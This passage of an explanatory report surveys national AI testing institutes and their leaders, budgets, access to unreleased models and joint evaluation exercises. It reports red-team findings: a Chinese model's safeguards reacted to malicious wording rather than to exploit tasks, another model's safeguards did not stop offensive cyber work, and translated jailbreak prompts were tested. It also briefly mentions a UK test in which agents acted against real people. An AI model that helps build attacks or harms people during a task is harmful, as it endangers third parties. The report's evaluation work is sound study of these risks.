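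Security concerns are a reasonable argument for withholding sensitive details, but not every report. Officials worried that people would use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report could show attackers which model to choose. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings in 2024. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

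The halt was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July but includes a stock market figure from 17 July. The centre found GLM-5.2 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw. Its safeguards seem to have responded more to malicious wording than to the task itself, and anyone running the downloaded model can remove them.

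The report also gave scores for American models with some of their safeguards switched off. On the full set of attack-building tasks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the goals and GLM-5.2 reached 21%. In August, Khanna cited a preliminary evaluation by US CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from a third Chinese developer, Moonshot. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. Perhaps Chinese models were an exception to the halt, though Khanna complained that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how such models manipulate content. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

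### The White House's growing role

The June executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. An official said the White House finished the resulting framework for testing models' hacking abilities by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Some officials had complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that US CAISI was already doing.

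Voluntary testing is only part of the government's influence over developers. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on new Anthropic models because of their offensive cyber abilities, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The centre can't delay a release, but its parent department can restrict who gets a model abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

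In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior American official who said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". It was not the practice in 2024, when UK AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then passed the results to Washington.

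Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House request covered these models too. An American review that ends just before release leaves the British no time for a pre-deployment test, even if nobody has formally refused them one.

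The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. If the report is right, developers can again give UK AISI early access, but the episode showed that the US government can interrupt that access quickly.

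The next day, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the American body to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The body had by then become CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the account, which relied on an unnamed White House official and did not name the three. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the body, which would have been around the time Burns arrived and left.

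In November, two unnamed former officials gave the Associated Press a slightly different account, in which CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts suggest more White House control, but neither establishes that the three officials have moved or that the formal chain of command has changed.

### Independence, influence and money

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information cited a practical reason, poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

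There is some case for having testers report to Cairncross, whose office has already influenced when companies share their models. Transformer argued that the American system for vetting models has little influence on what happens. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News, even though the leading American developers are based in its own country. There was no sign of extra money by November.

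CAISSI was close to politics even inside the Commerce Department, as Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek showed, but publication protected its findings. Whatever a minister chose to emphasise, readers of the V4 report could see that the benchmarks had been fixed in advance and that some results favoured DeepSeek. Without public reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if someone softened a finding about an American model. The halt to reports is therefore probably a greater threat to CAISSI's independence than the move towards the White House. Resuming them would answer much of the criticism, wherever its staff work.

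## Who leads testing in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, and what do the institutes test together?

Akiko Murakami leads Japan's institute and Kim Myuhng-joo leads South Korea's. Lam Kwok Yan was executive director of Singapore's in April 2025 and may well still hold the post. Canada divides the work between a federal office, whose head is hard to identify, and a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis have directed the CIFAR programme.

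There is no public evidence that any of these institutes has tested a leading American developer's model before release. The Korean institute's work on domestic projects comes closest to pre-deployment testing. Japan's institute, J-AISI, has tested publicly available models and written a lot of guidance. Singapore's institute has helped lead joint tests with other countries, and Canada's mainly funds research.

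### Japan

Murakami has run J-AISI since 2024, the year it opened. The job is part-time, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), a report on the institute's work with South Korea. She is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. Before joining Sompo in 2021, she spent about two decades at IBM, first researching how computers process language and then working on the Watson system, according to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*. She also founded a group that uses information technology in disaster relief.

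Because the director is part-time, the deputies probably matter more than usual. In July, J-AISI (2026) listed Satoshi Sekine, Suguru Nishimura and Kenji Hiramoto as deputies. It also listed an Evaluation and Research Team but did not name its head. In May, Sekine, who also works at the National Institute of Informatics, presented the overall plan for the institute's main benchmark project. He is therefore the most visible technical leader, though he may not manage the team.

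Until recently, the institute mostly helped others test. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers guides to evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), work on international standards, and a free testing tool that the institute released in September 2025. The tool turns the guides into test questions that a company can run on its own system. The report also lists building J-AISI's own ability to evaluate AI as a future task.

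J-AISI has since tested whether models can write code that attacks software, according to a report linked by 春夏冬. GLM-5.2, the open-weight Chinese model that US CAISI assessed in July, averaged 2.80 points out of 16 (about 18%), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 (about 33%). J-AISI judged GLM-5.2's ability to be limited. These percentages aren't comparable with US CAISI's, because the two institutes used different tasks and scoring.

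In a talk in May, *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), Murakami said the institute's purpose was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In her account, Britain and the United States build testing expertise inside government, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea draw on open-source software and research communities. Japan's plan is for companies and government to write benchmarks together, and for the government to be able to run them itself when it makes policy.

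JAI-Trust is the project to write those benchmarks. Its eight working groups cover bias, harm from conversations with AI, false information, risks specific to particular fields, jailbreaks, information leaks, agents and security. That range is much broader than that of the early British and American tests. But Murakami pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos because of its cyber skills, and said such models needed the kind of practical testing UK AISI was already doing.

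J-AISI is still small for that job. It had about 30 staff in March 2026 and planned to grow to about 60, though the prime minister had told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200, to match Britain.

J-AISI also has no publicly known right to see models early. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on exchanging evaluation methods (J-AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). Its May 2026 memorandum with OpenAI also covers benchmarks and cybersecurity, but commits the two sides only to discussion (J-AISI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2026). J-AISI's descriptions of the agreements don't mention access to unreleased models.

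### South Korea

The science ministry appointed Kim as the institute's first director on 12 November 2024, for a term ending on 11 November 2027. He had been a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, specialising in AI ethics and reliability, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*. The institute's AI Safety Framework Section runs evaluations, but the chart in Korea AISI's *Organization* does not name the section's head.

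When the institute opened, Kim promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. He repeated this position two years later in a ZDNet Korea interview, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). He said the institute supplies evidence about risks, which companies and the government use to decide whether to release a product or restrict some of its features. The institute can't approve or stop a release.

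Kim said his staff had carried out safety evaluations for the government's project to develop Korea's own foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). He said they had also taken part in checks at the internet company Kakao and at the National Assembly before those organisations put AI to use. These checks resemble pre-deployment tests because they came before people relied on the systems, but the models involved may already have been public.

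Kim said the institute had yet to solve the problem of getting access to frontier models before release, since companies don't invite it in just because it wants to test. Getting access would take diplomacy and formal arrangements as well as better testing skills. This fits the British minister Kanishka Narayan's remark that only the UK and the US see frontier models early.

In June 2026 Kim's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI, the fourth between the company and a national institute, according to Digital Today. They agreed to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to develop tests suited to Korean language and society. Five months later Kim was still asking for early access, so a memorandum is weak evidence, in Japan as well as South Korea, that an institute can test the developer's unreleased models.

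Kim argues for testing in South Korea partly because the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad doesn't establish that it is safe for Korean users. He also wants other countries to accept Korean results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every market. These aims conflict somewhat, because if results depend on language, a Korean score is weak evidence of how a model behaves in French. Countries could still accept each other's methods, and perhaps the results of tests in which language matters less.

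He also argued that question-and-answer tests are no longer enough for agents. Testers need to watch an agent use tools until it finishes a task. In a cyber test, they would follow it from finding a security hole to getting into the system and reaching its target. Such tests take longer and need repeated runs, so they cost more. Kim has asked the government for a sealed-off facility that Korean companies could share, so that an accident during a test couldn't spread to other systems. That is a sensible request given UK AISI's incident in July, when agents in a test acted against real people.

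In January 2025, Kim said the institute would not disclose evaluation results externally, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests were any good.

### Singapore

The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University became Singapore's AI safety institute in May 2024. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the institute works in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its purpose is to drive Singapore's evaluation and testing work and help fill gaps in the science of AI safety.

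Lam is a computing professor and an associate vice president of the university. He directed its research centre for privacy-preserving technologies from 2018 to 2025, according to SCAI's biography *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), which places him at the head of the institute in April 2025. He was a part-time consultant to INTERPOL on cyber and new technology from 2020 to 2023 and founded a university start-up, TAU Express, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Professor Lam Kwok Yan*. It is unclear who runs the evaluations from day to day, or how the centre and IMDA divide them.

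The institute's recent thinking is easier to establish than Lam's own. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper the institute published in July 2026 on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with instructions, documents, filters and perhaps access to customer accounts. A model that behaves well by itself may still leak information when connected to the bank's records.

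The paper covers how to identify the risks of a particular system, build a realistic test environment and choose representative data. It recommends assessing both the result and how the system reached it, and scoring with a combination of fixed rules, language models and people. The approach suits an institute with no known early access to frontier models, because a business can invite it to test a finished system without the model developer's involvement. But such testing would come too late to warn the developer about a dangerous ability before the model's release.

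### Canada

The federal government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to fund research and inform policy but gave it no regulatory powers, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The government gave CIFAR C$27 million for its part of the work, The Logic reported. The money pays for joint research projects and helps the AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire scientists to study safety.

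Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, became co-directors of CIFAR's programme in December 2024 (Brooks, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, 2024). Régis still held the post in January 2026 (CIFAR, *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada*, 2026). The two direct the institute's research programme, not the federal office, though they are sometimes taken for the heads of the whole institute.

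The projects include a tool to detect foreign interference, research on models that memorise private information, and work on AI-assisted coding and autonomous chemistry laboratories, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Régis told the outlet that the programme mattered because there was still a lot researchers didn't know about AI safety. In February 2026 the programme also funded four Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This research may eventually produce better tests, but funding it is not pre-deployment testing.

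In a 2026 paper, which UK AISI also summarised, the Canadian institute did, however, argue that testers should be as transparent as possible about the aim and method of an evaluation. They would withhold only sensitive material, such as questions about weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. That would be considerably more open than the policy Kim described in 2025.

### The International Network

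All four institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with members from Australia, the European Union, France, Kenya, the UK and the US. The UK coordinates the network, which began in November 2024 under American leadership as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Accounts differ slightly on the dates of the new name and Britain's new role. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* places both around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Murakami's slides date the British role to November 2025 and the renaming to February 2026. December is probably right for the renaming, since a British government announcement used the new name that month.

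Like the British and American bodies, the Network has dropped "Safety" from its name. Kim had told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use, and that cooperation remained strong despite changes in US policy. The US hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote afterwards that US CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

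### What the joint exercises tested

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to experiment with ways of testing models.

| Exercise | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | General knowledge, invented answers and several languages, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Safety rules in ten languages, using Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 |
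| July 2025 | UK, Singapore and Japan | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

In the first exercise, the institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's score, as had happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the joint UK–US tests. If two countries publish different scores for one model, readers need to know whether both countries used the same prompts, settings and rules for marking answers.

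In the second exercise, the institutes studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The languages included English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model judged the answers.

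Translation can distort such a test. A literal translation may make a harmful request harmless or baffling, so testers learn little about the model's safeguards from a harmless answer. The request may also refer to a law or custom that doesn't exist where people speak the language. Testers therefore need translators who can adapt the situation as well as the words.

The automated judge can also create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and the judge catches all of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers in English and 8% in Telugu, the measured rates will be 11.8% and 17.2%. The model will look more dangerous in Telugu, but the whole gap of 5.4 percentage points comes from the judge's errors. Having people mark a sample of the answers in each language can expose this, provided they agree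 on what counts as unsafe.

The third exercise extended testing to agents. Singapore led the tests on leaks and fraud, and the UK led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI said the goal was to advance the science of evaluating agents and work towards common practices.

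Agents are harder to test consistently because testers must also match the tools, the practice environment and the number of steps allowed. Giving every model the same number of steps doesn't fully solve this, because some models, like o1 in 2024, gain more than others from longer runs.

It is uncertain whether the US took part in the later exercises. The published lists for the second and third exercises include nine members but not the US. J-AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました。* reports ten participating countries, so the lists may be incomplete.

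These exercises differ from pre-deployment tests in both timing and purpose. Testers could use models that were already available, so they didn't need early access, and no developer was waiting for their findings before a release. The technical aims can also conflict. Elicitation means adapting the method to each model to bring out more of its ability, but testers need to keep the method the same to compare results between countries.

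### From joint tests to written guidance

There is no sign of a fourth exercise in 2026. The Network seems to have spent the year writing guidance based on its experience. Members met in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. The document is mainly for independent evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, make scores comparable, elicit a model's abilities, and keep logs that help testers find faults.

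France's institute also wrote a paper on testing with limited resources, which UK AISI summarised along with the Singaporean and Canadian papers. The French institute advised testers to work out first which decision their results will inform and what result would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This advice is useful for institutes as small as J-AISI. The Network's next guidance will focus on agents.

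Some members also work in pairs. South Korea's institute has studied agent safety with a Singaporean research organisation. In October 2026, 30 people from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, according to 春夏冬. The Japanese institute explained JAI-Trust, and the Korean institute presented its work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. They discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, but did not announce a joint test.
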